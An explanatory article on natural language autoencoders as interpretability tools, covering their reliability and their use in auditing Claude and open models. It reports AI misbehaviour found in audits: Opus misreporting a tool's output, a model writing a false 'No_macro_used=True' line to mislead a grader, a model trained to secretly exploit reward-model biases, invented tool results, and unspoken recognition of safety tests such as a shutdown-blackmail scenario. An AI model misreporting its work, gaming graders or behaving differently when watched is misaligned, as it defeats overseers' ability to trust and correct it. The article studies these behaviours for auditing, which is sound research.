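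Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the text's passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French before the reconstructor read them. Each change should keep the meaning but destroy a code that depends on order or exact wording. FVE fell only a little, and the drop didn't grow during training.

Compressing the text to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, as did rewriting it to remove contradictions. Both changes also remove content, so a drop is expected even without a code. But the effect may have grown late in training, which is what a code made of content would produce. For example, the verbalizer might invent a quotation about a white jacket whenever the activation had some unrelated property. A paraphrase would keep the jacket, so the paraphrase test would miss this code. The results make a code in the wording unlikely, but they don't establish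 how much of the information is carried by false details.

### Changing a rhyme by editing the text

Researchers can also use an NLA to change what the target model does. They edit the verbalizer's text, have the reconstructor turn the edited text into an activation, and use the result to steer the model. In the best-known example, Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", usually ending the second line with "rabbit".

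At the line break, before Opus has written any of the second line, the verbalizer's text mentions a rabbit again and again. It also contains plenty of nonsense, including the white jacket, which appears nowhere in the prompt. If the repeated mentions reflect a planned rhyme, changing them should change the ending. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions of the text through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other, which gives a direction $\Delta$ leading from the rabbit version to the mouse version. Then they added it to the real activation at the line break:

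$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The strength $\alpha$ sets the size of the push relative to the activation, so at 0.5 the push is half as long as the activation. Using the difference between the two reconstructions, rather than inserting the rebuilt activation directly, should largely cancel errors that the reconstructor makes in both.

At strengths of 0.5 and above, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the change worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the rebuilt mouse version, nothing changed. The same replacement worked on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, where the researchers used an NLA for the layer in which earlier research had located the planning. The Opus NLA may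 therefore read a layer that isn't the best place to change the plan.

Pushing Opus towards "mouse" might make it more likely to write that word whether or not it had been planning "rabbit", which would be a simpler explanation for the new endings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and a further experiment avoids the problem. They gave Opus a system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) with a formula that rewards even numbers. A user then asked for a random odd number. Opus answered 42 and didn't mention the reward, but the verbalizer's text did.

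This time the researchers edited the text so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and applied the resulting difference at a single position in the system prompt. Opus gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit didn't insert the word "odd", so it can't have worked by promoting that word. The researchers conclude that the text captured a belief about the reward, and that this belief influenced the answer. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the answer, but not that it held a belief. They argue that it could equally hold a representation of the instructions, in which case editing it would have the same effect as editing the prompt. The behaviour also depended on the size of the reward and on details of how the researchers ran the model, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

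### Replies in Russian

The message that Opus answered in Russian was written entirely in English. It came from a distressed user who was awake at 3 AM, drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room. Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka", the most obvious possible cause, with "champagne". The verbalizer had also mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. At "next", its text included "the text opens with Russian", and at "sitting" it described broken English, probably translated from Russian. The first claim is literally false, but it was a useful clue, and it was supported by an SAE feature for Russia that also became active at "next".

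They then searched the verbalizer's output for the names of languages in five conversations in which Opus had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the language Opus later used came up long before the switch and other foreign languages hardly came up, so the verbalizer wasn't just mentioning languages at random.

Opus seemed to be searching English messages for signs of the user's native language. The researchers suspected that it had learned this from faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the reply in the original language. Inferring the original language would help a model predict the reply in these cases. The researchers looked for such examples in the training data and found them.

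This is the strongest of the audit cases because the NLA pointed to something outside the model that anyone with access to the data could check. The examples make the explanation likely but don't prove that it accounts for all the switches. Training a version of the model without those examples would show whether it does.

### A tool that returned 492

Automated tests had also found that Opus sometimes misreported what its tools returned. In one case, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 as if the tool had returned it. This could have been deliberate deception, or Opus could have worked out the answer itself and reported that instead.

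Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the verbalizer's text suggested Opus had calculated 491 in advance and gone back to that answer. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends in 91" were active while Opus read the question, before it used the tool, and that they outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result.

The verbalizer's text also mentioned deception, but only from the false report onwards. At the position after "491", it included "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." A plan to deceive should have shown up before the answer, so the researchers concluded that Opus had registered the mismatch after it had answered. As a further check, they had Opus write the user's next message, and it produced replies such as "hmm, are you sure?"

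The NLA has a smaller role in the earlier system card's account, where features related to deception raised the suspicion, the attribution graph revealed the precomputed answer, and Anthropic used the verbalizer to look at what happened afterwards. The two accounts agree about what Opus did but differ on whether the NLA was used as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend, to supply the idea that the graph confirmed.

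### A name that wasn't in the prompt

In another case from the system card, Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 about animal welfare, using a formatting tag from experiments that researchers had published in December 2024. In those experiments, Claude was supposedly working with a fictional company, Jones Foods, that wanted it to dismiss concerns about animal welfare. Opus gave an ordinary answer, but the verbalizer's texts mentioned Jones Foods, which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply, and several gave the date as December 2024.

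The name can't have come from the wording of the prompt. But because the verbalizer is itself a version of Opus 4.6, it may have supplied the name, as in Li and colleagues' experiments with invented people. The activation might have contained only the unusual tag and the topic. The better evidence is that an early version of Opus 4.6 wrote openly about the fictional instructions when given the same prompt.

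### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

A safety test is less informative if a model behaves well because it recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness and usually measure it by checking whether the model mentions being tested. That method looks unreliable for Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested the model before release, found that it mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked about a single interaction, Opus 4.6 recognised it as an evaluation 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

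In one of its tests, Anthropic checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after the model learns that he is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion that the situation was artificial. The verbalizer's text did contain that suspicion, and included the line "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

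To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random positions from each of Opus's responses and had the verbalizer describe them. Another model judged whether each description referred to a test. If any of the 50 did, they counted the transcript as showing awareness of a test. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

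On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware of being tested. On 7 of those 10, Opus itself never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. For SWE-bench, the verbalizer's text sometimes included the benchmark's name.

The researchers applied the method to real use to see how often it flags conversations outside tests. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

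A transcript counts if the judge flags even one of its 50 descriptions, so the result is very sensitive to errors. If the judge wrongly flags one description in a thousand, and the errors are independent, the chance of flagging a transcript by mistake is $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 5%. With one error in 200, it is 22%. The low rate on Claude.ai shows that errors are rare for ordinary chats. They could be more common for exam questions, where a description of the format can easily read like a reference to a test. The researchers found that telling the two apart was the hardest part of building the judge.

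The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail evaluation, Opus expressed suspicion in words more often than the NLA detected it. This is partly because the 50 sampled positions cover little of a response several thousand words long. But sampling can't explain why the descriptions also lacked any mention of suspicion at positions right next to the words in which Opus expressed it.

### Three ways of changing the suspicion

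There is no known right answer about whether a model suspects it is being tested, so the NLA's measurements can't be checked against one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions in ways that should make suspicion stronger or weaker, such as by comparing tests with real use.

The researchers also changed Opus's activations. They computed a direction for "being tested" by subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a prompt stating that the model was being tested. Adding this direction while Opus worked raised the NLA's measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure. Both effects appeared even on evaluations where Opus never mentioned a test. However, the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads. The result shows that the verbalizer can put this direction into words, which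 it might do even if Opus had formed no suspicion of its own.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. The measure stayed the same or fell on all eleven, though several differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

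All three results went in the expected direction, and the researchers conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken evaluation awareness. They caution that a measure of 20% doesn't mean Opus believes it is being tested 20% of the time, and that the choice of 50 positions is arbitrary. They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

Šekrst and Geld object that the tests don't show what the activation represents. The activation might encode only that a prompt is artificial or formatted like a benchmark, without any belief about being tested, and the measure would respond in the same way. For example, rewriting the chemistry question made it more realistic but also removed the lettered options, so a representation of "exam question" would have weakened too.

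Opus's behaviour is some evidence that more than formatting is involved. In experiments for the system card, Anthropic suppressed several directions related to being tested. Suppressing the direction that distinguishes testing from ordinary conversation made Opus mention tests less and misbehave moderately more, mainly by complying with harmful requests. Suppressing random directions had much smaller effects. So Opus uses this information, and it may look somewhat safer in tests than it would be in real use. But Anthropic adds that noticing a test may be part of how Opus recognises attempts at misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

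A model already known to recognise evaluations would allow a better test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its response whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. Ten probes, activation oracles and a method that translates activations into likely words all failed to predict it reliably. The study didn't include NLAs, so how well they would do is unknown. METR (2026), an independent organisation that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk assessment for Opus 4.6, recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

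### Finding a hidden objective

In another experiment, the researchers knew the answer from the start because Anthropic had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit reward models, which score a model's responses during training. The researchers made up an Oxford study listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They trained the model on documents about this study, then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

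An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the cause of the odd behaviour. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting the biases of reward models, not just that every recipe contained chocolate. With an NLA and no access to the training data, the agent succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, applied the NLA to the response and found text about "known reward model biases".

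The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also learned about the fake study and may have supplied some of this knowledge itself instead of reading it from the activations. That matters less here than it did for Jones Foods. The NLA's training data contained nothing about the study, so the knowledge came from the audited model's weights either way, and the point of the audit was to find out that the model had it.

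Two of the researchers' choices also helped the NLA. They chose a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Explanations from NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through, the depth they used for Opus 4.6, mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor facing an unknown objective wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also added a grading rule to count evidence from inside the model, after finding that the original grader gave it too little weight.

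When the agent could search the training data, its success depended on which data it had. Given only the text from the first stage of training, it often searched for "reward model" and found the fake study almost at once, and the NLA added nothing. Given all the data, it mostly looked in the later stages, and the NLA helped. The NLA helped the agent connect a behaviour with the reason for it, but didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found in any of these conditions.

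### Cost and later audits

In training an NLA for the open model Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on sixteen high-end graphics processors. Once trained, the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation. Reading every position becomes impractical when a transcript exceeds roughly ten thousand tokens, so auditors have to choose which positions to read. Researchers outside Anthropic can try the method on several open models through Neuronpedia.

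Training a new NLA for every version of a model would cost too much. For the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic trained the verbalizer on an early version of the model and kept using it on later ones, where its output still seemed relevant. Studies of smaller models support this reuse. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied NLAs to lightly retrained versions of the models they were built for, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models trained to hint at a secret word, like those in the tests of activation oracles. Verbalizers built for the original models produced the word at 14% to 27% of positions, though they may sometimes have inferred it from the hints.

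Anthropic also used NLAs in its audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. During training, that model had to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts that run a stored series of commands. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The verbalizer's text described the line as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the work, though the model wrote nothing about a grader. Anyone can see from the code that the line is false, but the intention behind it is harder to check. The experiment with rewarded even numbers explored the same kind of unspoken reasoning about grading in Opus 4.6, on a much simpler task.

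## Whether the autoencoder's descriptions are true

Anthropic's verbalizer described a line of Claude Mythos Preview's code as a trick to mislead a grader, but no one can confirm that from the code alone. Reconstruction is the only test that every such description goes through. A good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true, because false descriptions can allow equally good reconstructions.

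### Four states and four sentences

Suppose a model has only four internal states, and the verbalizer can write only four sentences, each true of one state:

- The model is planning a rhyme.
- The model suspects a test.
- The model has already worked out the answer.
- The model takes the user for a Russian speaker.

The reconstructor can tell the states apart only if each has its own sentence. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair them. If $\pi(h)$ is the sentence for state $h$, the reconstructor just has to learn the pairing and run it backwards:

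$$\text{AR}(\text{AV}(h)) = \pi^{-1}(\pi(h)) = h$$

This works for all 24 pairings, so each has zero error and explains 100% of the variance. Only one pairing gives every state its true sentence, and in nine pairings every sentence is false.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that the meanings of any such autoencoder's texts can be exchanged in a consistent way without changing any reconstruction score, as long as the reconstructor reverses the exchange before it reads them. Someone who reads the texts as ordinary English then gets different claims about the model.

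Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction rewards text for identifying an activation, which is different from describing what the activation does. They imagine a description that names words the activation responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then says that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the apologetic words to find the activation, so the claim about breaking bad news gently, which matters more to a reader, could be false. Replacing that claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation.

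A real NLA won't necessarily end up with false sentences, and two parts of its training make them less likely. The first is a limit on length, often 150 tokens. Training tends to remove words that don't help the reconstructor, because they take up room that other words could use. But the limit gives true sentences no advantage over false ones that are equally short and distinctive.

The other is the warm start on Claude's summaries of the text. If these are mostly true, the NLA starts close to the true pairing, and moving away from it would increase reconstruction error. For example, if the verbalizer swapped two of the four sentences, the reconstructor would make errors on half the states until it adapted. By the same reasoning, though, training would do little to correct an NLA that started with false sentences.

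### Starting from false descriptions

Two researchers tried this in an experiment that Denamganaï cites. They used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start.

They first added the same sentence to the end of every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The saying comes from the Roman senator Cato and presumably has nothing to do with what Qwen computes. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with this sentence. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 of its 780 steps. Because the sentence never changed, it couldn't help the reconstructor tell one activation from another, and it used up part of the 150 tokens.

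In a harder version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, for example by comparing the momentum of a list to the city's merchant networks. Only 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage after 100 steps, and 0.6% after 200. Training seems to remove text that carries no information about the activation.

But false text can still carry information. For the main experiment, Claude had to work out what a model would probably be representing and then write related falsehoods instead. Given an advert for a workshop on Latin American textile pictures, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Some of what it wrote was still true, and it nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly.

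| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

For the last two rows, Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new passages into separate claims and judged each claim against its passage. The two finished NLAs explain almost the same amount of variance, but one makes about ten times as many true claims as the other. The ordinary NLA also lost most of its true claims during reinforcement learning, while its reconstructions improved.

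Part of the reason is that reconstruction depends mainly on the last paragraph of a description, which quotes the end of the passage and suggests what comes next. In earlier work, removing that paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two hardly affected it. The researchers also trained an NLA on last paragraphs alone, and it reached 0.67. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly, so the experiment doesn't show that an NLA can rebuild activations from falsehoods alone. The false claims may have helped too, if they varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn.

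### How often real descriptions are wrong

NLAs for larger models make true claims more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic found that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of its claims about entities such as people and places, and 24% of its claims about details. However, its reconstructions explain 0.61 of the variance, which is less than those of the small Qwen NLA.

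*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models. A judge model compared each claim in the descriptions with the text before the activation. In a separate test, the judge saw only the description and had to pick the text's real continuation from ten options.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Right continuation picked |
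|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 99% |

Some of the unsupported claims may be true of the model, because we can't tell from the text what the model was planning, for example. Others are mistakes. One passage gave the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave it as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell. Both names are wrong, but the description still conveys that the passage is about to give someone's real name. That helps a great deal in picking the continuation, so a description can be useful even when it is mostly false.

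Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed flat during training. They had expected it to fall, because removing a true claim from a description raised the reconstruction error more than removing a false one. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs for three open models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

Šekrst and Geld also point out that in the removal test, false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. A score that measured truth would treat all false claims alike. The reconstructor seems to respond to how close a claim is to the right subject, and a wrong name of the right kind is fairly close. Both trends were noisy, and the test covered only claims about the text, not claims such as "the model is trying to mislead the grader".

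Anthropic advises auditors to look for recurring themes rather than rely on single claims. Random inventions should differ from one position to the next, whereas something the model is really representing should keep coming up, as Russian did in the descriptions long before Opus 4.6 switched languages. This advice is sensible and fits the higher accuracy for themes, but systematic errors can also recur. Several descriptions mentioned the fictional company Jones Foods, and the verbalizer may have supplied the name from its own memory every time.

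### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims. The audit covered 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model changed each claim to a false alternative and left the rest of the description alone. If $r(z)$ is the reconstruction score of a description $z$, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and $z_{\neg c}$ is the same description with claim $c$ changed, the effect of the claim is

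$$\Delta r(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c})$$

Suppose a description scores 0.84 and changing "Boston" to "Denver" lowers the score to 0.83. The reconstruction then hardly depends on the city. The real descriptions scored 0.84 on average, and only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. The share was 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10 and 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02.

The edits had to be small for this to work. The first model Dingeto tried often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made about seven times as many claims seem to matter.

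The 2% figure is probably too low, because the test misses a lot. In a control with topics the activation was known to encode, the reconstruction score identified the right topic only 28% of the time. Descriptions also repeat topics, so changing one mention may leave others that serve the same purpose. The figure means that a good reconstruction is no evidence of truth for nearly all of the claims, not that only 2% of them are true.

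Dingeto concludes that a description's score depends on its gist. Paraphrasing the description preserved 89% of the score, while blanking out the content words preserved only 4%. Probes recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as well as they recovered the gist, so many details were probably missing from the activations and made up by the verbalizer.

Invented details may still matter when there are many of them. Another test on Anthropic's public NLAs replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in each description with others of the same kind. The variance explained fell by 0.39, compared with 0.10 when the topics and style were rewritten. One possible explanation for both tests' results is that names convey the gist together. For example, "Bing Maps" and "Redmond" both point to Microsoft, so changing only one does little harm.

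### Private codes

Dingeto also trained NLAs for toy models whose activations had known contents. The toy models learned from 120,000 stories built from a template, each with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the activation from a point before the activity, so it couldn't contain the activity or the ending.

In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer's text began "A story about Mia at the market carrying a mirror" and scored 0.94. The reconstructor was relying on the false words, since changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1, while changing "Mia", which was correct, lowered it by only 0.01.

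Dingeto tested whether the two models had developed a private code by giving the descriptions to a reconstructor that had not been trained with this verbalizer. For the suspect parts of the story, the share of claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims that had affected the score still did. All five NLAs with standard training had developed such codes.

The four-sentence problem can therefore arise without anyone intending it, at least with a vocabulary of a few dozen words, where a code is easy to learn. Released NLAs show less sign of it. The Qwen NLA's score survives when its descriptions are paraphrased, which wouldn't happen if the score depended on a code based on exact wording. Denamganaï found that a reconstructor from another family of NLAs did no worse on the Qwen NLA's descriptions than the original reconstructor. For Gemma 3 12B, the original reconstructor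 did better, so that NLA may have some private conventions.

### Choosing between a true account and a close rival

An auditor usually has a specific suspicion to check. Denamganaï tested whether descriptions help with this, using just under a hundred real conversations for each of two models. A language model wrote a short true account of each conversation and several altered versions with one or two details changed. For example, "trademark" might become "copyright". A monitor then had to rank the true account above the altered versions.

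Monitors can sometimes spot the true account from its style alone. Denamganaï therefore used each monitor's score with evidence from the wrong conversation as a baseline, and reported how much of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score was closed by the right evidence. When monitors had to find which conversation an account described, those using the Qwen2.5-7B NLA closed 58% to 74% of the gap. When the task was to pick the true account from its close rivals, a language model reading the NLA's descriptions closed 12%, or about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. The same language model closed 92% to 100% when it read the transcript.

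An auditor could answer these questions from the transcript without an NLA, so Denamganaï added one that can't be answered that way. The model had answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and the monitor had to work out whether the hint was the reason for the model's choice. A simple probe could find this information in the activation, but the verbalizer's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors reading them recovered little of it.

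### Facts that the model couldn't report

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) provide the best evidence for NLAs in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They looked for information that Qwen3-8B extracts from a text but can't report when prompted. The information was a blogger's age from a blog post, the date an old book was written from its text, and a writer's first language from an essay in English. They removed any texts that gave the answer away.

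Qwen answered each question from the text, and then from NLA descriptions of activations at four to eight random positions in it. The researchers worded the questions in 32 ways, and Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for almost every wording. In the earlier tests of verbalizers, a model given only the text usually did as well or better. The results may differ because a writer's first language affects the whole text, so descriptions can identify it even when most of their details are wrong.

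However, the advantage depends on which model is reading. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model would have less to gain. The verbalizer had also been trained on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have led it to mention things that Qwen normally doesn't.

Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions at the invented result contained phrases such as "mock license records". Such phrases appeared for only about 1% of honest transcripts. The results varied so much between training runs that the researchers don't use this test to compare NLAs.

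### Rewarding true claims

The most direct repair is to pay the verbalizer for being right. After 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, Bazzani and Mossing ran 50 more in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored each description from 1 to 9. It checked claims about the text against the text, and claims about what would come next against four continuations written by the model. With $s$ for this score, the reward became

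$$\text{reward} = \text{reconstruction reward} + 0.0213 \times \frac{s - 5}{4}$$

A perfect description therefore gains 0.0213, and a mostly invented one loses the same amount, which is enough to account for about half of the variation in the reward. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The only clear drawback was that the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. Claims about the model's inner state, which auditors want most, do not affect the reward because Opus cannot check them, so they remain as uncertain as before.

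When the researchers used the reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague. One passage was about a Korean language event that gave out Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA trained with the reward throughout called it an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", which is true but not very useful.

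A narrower reward avoids some of this. In a test on Qwen3.6-27B, the verbalizer received a higher reward when the names and numbers in its descriptions appeared in the text. After 800 steps, the share of names and numbers that appeared in the text had risen from 12% to 42%, while the variance explained stayed at about 0.42. The reward depends only on exact matches, so a name from the text would still count if the description said something false about it.

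Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstruction task. In their version, called Flow-NLA, the reconstructor gets a noisy copy of the activation and uses the text to remove the noise. Suppose an activation could point left, right, up or down, and the text narrows this to left or right. An ordinary reconstructor would guess the average of the two, which is no direction at all. It does no better than without the text, so the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement. In Flow-NLA, if the noisy copy could be either right or up, the text helps by ruling out up.

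Flow-NLA lowered the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted by the text from 78% to 61% for Gemma 3 12B and from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, and its descriptions were about as useful for making predictions.

Dingeto's fix is to add an objective to the target model's training so that simple probes can read chosen facts from its activations. In the toy stories, this removed the codes, and the verbalizer's descriptions gave those facts correctly almost every time. In a small real model, Pythia-160M, the verbalizer's words were correct 44% to 46% of the time, compared with 6% without the added objective. A developer has to choose the facts in advance, and most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the objective.

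### Predicting what a change to the prompt will do

Even a true description may not help an auditor predict when the model would have acted differently. The prompt-edit study by Karvonen and colleagues tested this with 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, such as the one about renaming "max" and "min". The researchers had already run each edit 30 times. A claim counted as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less.

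A language model read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads activations, and each call to the NLA returned descriptions of up to 32 positions. The table shows how often a true claim received a higher probability than a false one, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With NLA | With activation oracle | With SAE |
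|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.808 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.654 | 0.784 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA. More calls and more positions made no difference. Opus changed its answer on 10% to 16% of claims after using the NLA, so the predictors weren't ignoring the tools. It mostly switched to predicting that the edit would do nothing. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

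In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool. The NLA's descriptions at that point were about generating examples of famous streamers, and xQc is one. Opus therefore predicted that changing the default setting would have no effect, but Gemma stopped looking up "xqc" when it was changed. Without the descriptions, Opus had leaned towards the right answer.

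For true claims, the NLA's descriptions stated that the relevant part of the prompt caused the behaviour in only 3 of 479 cases (0.6%). Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what would have happened with a different prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, because Denamganaï's probe could detect whether a hint had caused an answer.

Karvonen and colleagues also question whether NLAs suggest causes that nobody would otherwise think of. They described four behaviours from Anthropic's NLA paper to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training data ended before the paper appeared, and asked for the five most likely causes of each. Opus 4.1 named the faulty training data among its first three guesses for the replies in Russian in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions of the behaviours,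 which may have made guessing easier.

In a post about their study, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what it means for audits at Anthropic, where three of the four researchers work. They note that they tested mostly simple behaviours, and that audits are often about what a model believed rather than what caused its behaviour. But a finding that a model saw its bypass of a permission as legitimate is only reassuring if it means that the model wouldn't have done it otherwise, which is a claim about cause. They recommend separating what a tool revealed from what the transcript already showed, and treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations.

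To run such a test, Šekrst and Geld propose that an auditor change the causal claim in the description and compare the activations that the old and new descriptions produce. If the activations are the same, the reconstruction score does not support the claim, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If they differ, the auditor can steer the model with the difference, as in the experiment that turned "rabbit" into "mouse", and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld also want developers to publish the rate of false claims about the text alongside the variance explained, as a minimum estimate of how often claims about the model's processing are wrong.

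## How readers judge answers that come with explanations

Šekrst and Geld want developers to publish how often an explanation tool makes false claims. Auditors could use that figure, but most chatbot users would never see it. They get an answer with supporting text and have to decide whether to believe the answer. Researchers have measured how well people do this, mostly with ordinary model-generated text rather than descriptions of a model's activations.

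### Exam problems with half the answers wrong

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, whom the researchers expected to be able to follow an explanation but not solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Unlike in the TxGNN pilot, someone who accepted every answer would score only 50%.

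The researchers assigned 25 people at random to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups each saw the answer with one kind of text:

- **Reasoning trace:** the chain of thought that R1 wrote before answering.
- **Summary:** a shorter version of the trace by a second model, similar to what the big commercial chatbots show.
- **One-sided explanation:** a case for the answer by another model, DeepSeek-V3.
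- **For and against:** V3's reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

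All four kinds of text led people to accept more right answers. Only the one-sided explanation also led them to accept more wrong ones, and the increase was small, at about four percentage points.

Palod and colleagues nevertheless report that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which is the last column of the table. If $r$ is the share of right answers that people accept and $w$ the share of wrong ones, and half of all answers are wrong, then

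$$\text{false trust} = \frac{w}{r + w}$$

For the answer alone, this is 54.2/(60.4 + 54.2), or 47.3%, the highest of the five. The figure is lower for the one-sided explanation because, although people who saw it accepted more wrong answers, they also accepted many more right ones. The researchers suggest that people who see only an answer have too little information to tell right answers from wrong ones. That is reasonable, but it implies the explanations helped.

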